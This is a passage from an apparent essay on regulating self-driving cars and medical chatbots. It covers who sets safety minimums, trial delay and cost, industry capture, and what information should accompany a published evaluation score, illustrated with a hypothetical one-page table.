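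Developers know the most about how their systems fail, but they should not set the standard alone because they benefit most from a lenient one. Independent experts can judge whether a measure tracks dangerous driving, but knowing statistics gives them no special authority to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear. The public has a right to be heard on that question, though people may need better information first. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 92% of participants underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023.

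Elected politicians, or regulators who answer to them, should therefore make the final choice of minimum after hearing from the people affected. Experts can then design the measures. The British process roughly follows this pattern. This approach will not produce agreement, but those who lose the argument can see who made the decision and try to change it.

### Delay, cost and capture

Britain will probably take more than three years to get from the act to a complete set of rules. If self-driving cars are much safer, people will die because of the delay. A trial of a language model can take so long that few people still use the model when the trial ends.

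Asking for less evidence when less is at stake, as Cook and Hatala recommend, partly answers the complaint about delay. A company can start with a few supervised cars and face stricter tests as its fleet grows. Some evidence also remains useful when the system changes. If a study finds that patients leave out important symptoms, that is worth checking with any new chatbot, because the finding is about patients. But the complaint is fair when a regulator demands the same proof for a small pilot as for a national service.

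Few smaller companies could pay for a trial with 36,600 patients. Health services could reduce the cost by testing several chatbots in one trial. Testing three chatbots with a shared control group takes four groups of patients, instead of the six needed for separate trials. Writing down the decision and the weakest step takes very little effort, and may show that a planned test isn't worth doing.

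Capture by industry is harder to prevent. Companies with a lot of money at stake can afford to answer every consultation. Industry respondents told the Department for Transport that a standard above "careful and competent" would be unrealistic and impossible to measure, and the department relied partly on this argument. They may be right, but they would have had the same reason to say so if they were wrong. Developers usually write their own safety cases. Cook and Hatala compare the writer of a validity argument to a lawyer addressing a jury. They ask for an honest and complete case, but a company writing its own has reasons to leave things out. A company may also advertise that it meets a safety standard when assessors have checked only the hardware.

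Informal judgement is at least as easy for companies to sway as a written argument, and harder for outsiders to challenge. A written argument gives critics specific claims to dispute, and a regulator can require the company to pay for reviewers whom the regulator chooses. But critics also need data to check the claims, so a written argument offers much less protection where companies can keep their mileage private, as Waymo's competitors largely did.

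### What to publish with a score

A published score should come with enough information for readers to judge whether the score supports their own decision. For a hypothetical medical chatbot, that information could fit on one page.

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The decision | Whether adults with a new symptom may use the chatbot without a nurse |
| The system | The exact model version, its instructions and the date of the test |
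| What the score counts | Patients who chose the right level of urgency, in the judgement of three doctors |
| The result | 174 of 200 patients, or 87% (95% confidence interval: 82% to 91%) |
| The comparison | 150 of 200 similar patients, or 75%, who used whatever they normally would |
| The minimum | 170 of 200, set by the health service after consulting patients and doctors |
| What the test left out | Children, and adults who don't read English |
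| Who paid and who checked | The developer paid, and a university that the health service chose ran the test |
| The weakest step | Nobody has tested whether these patients recover better |
| What would retire the measure | Any of the conditions below |

Evaluators should set the conditions for retiring a measure before they know which companies would benefit. The health service might stop using this score if reviewers found that more than 5% of the cases had the wrong answer, if developers had trained their models on the cases, or if all the leading chatbots scored too close together to tell apart. It should also stop if a trial found that patients using higher-scoring chatbots didn't get help any sooner.

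Kane points out that rejecting one use of a score doesn't necessarily discredit the score. After such a trial, the health service should no longer approve chatbots based on this test. A developer could still use it to check whether a new version was worse at recognising emergencies.
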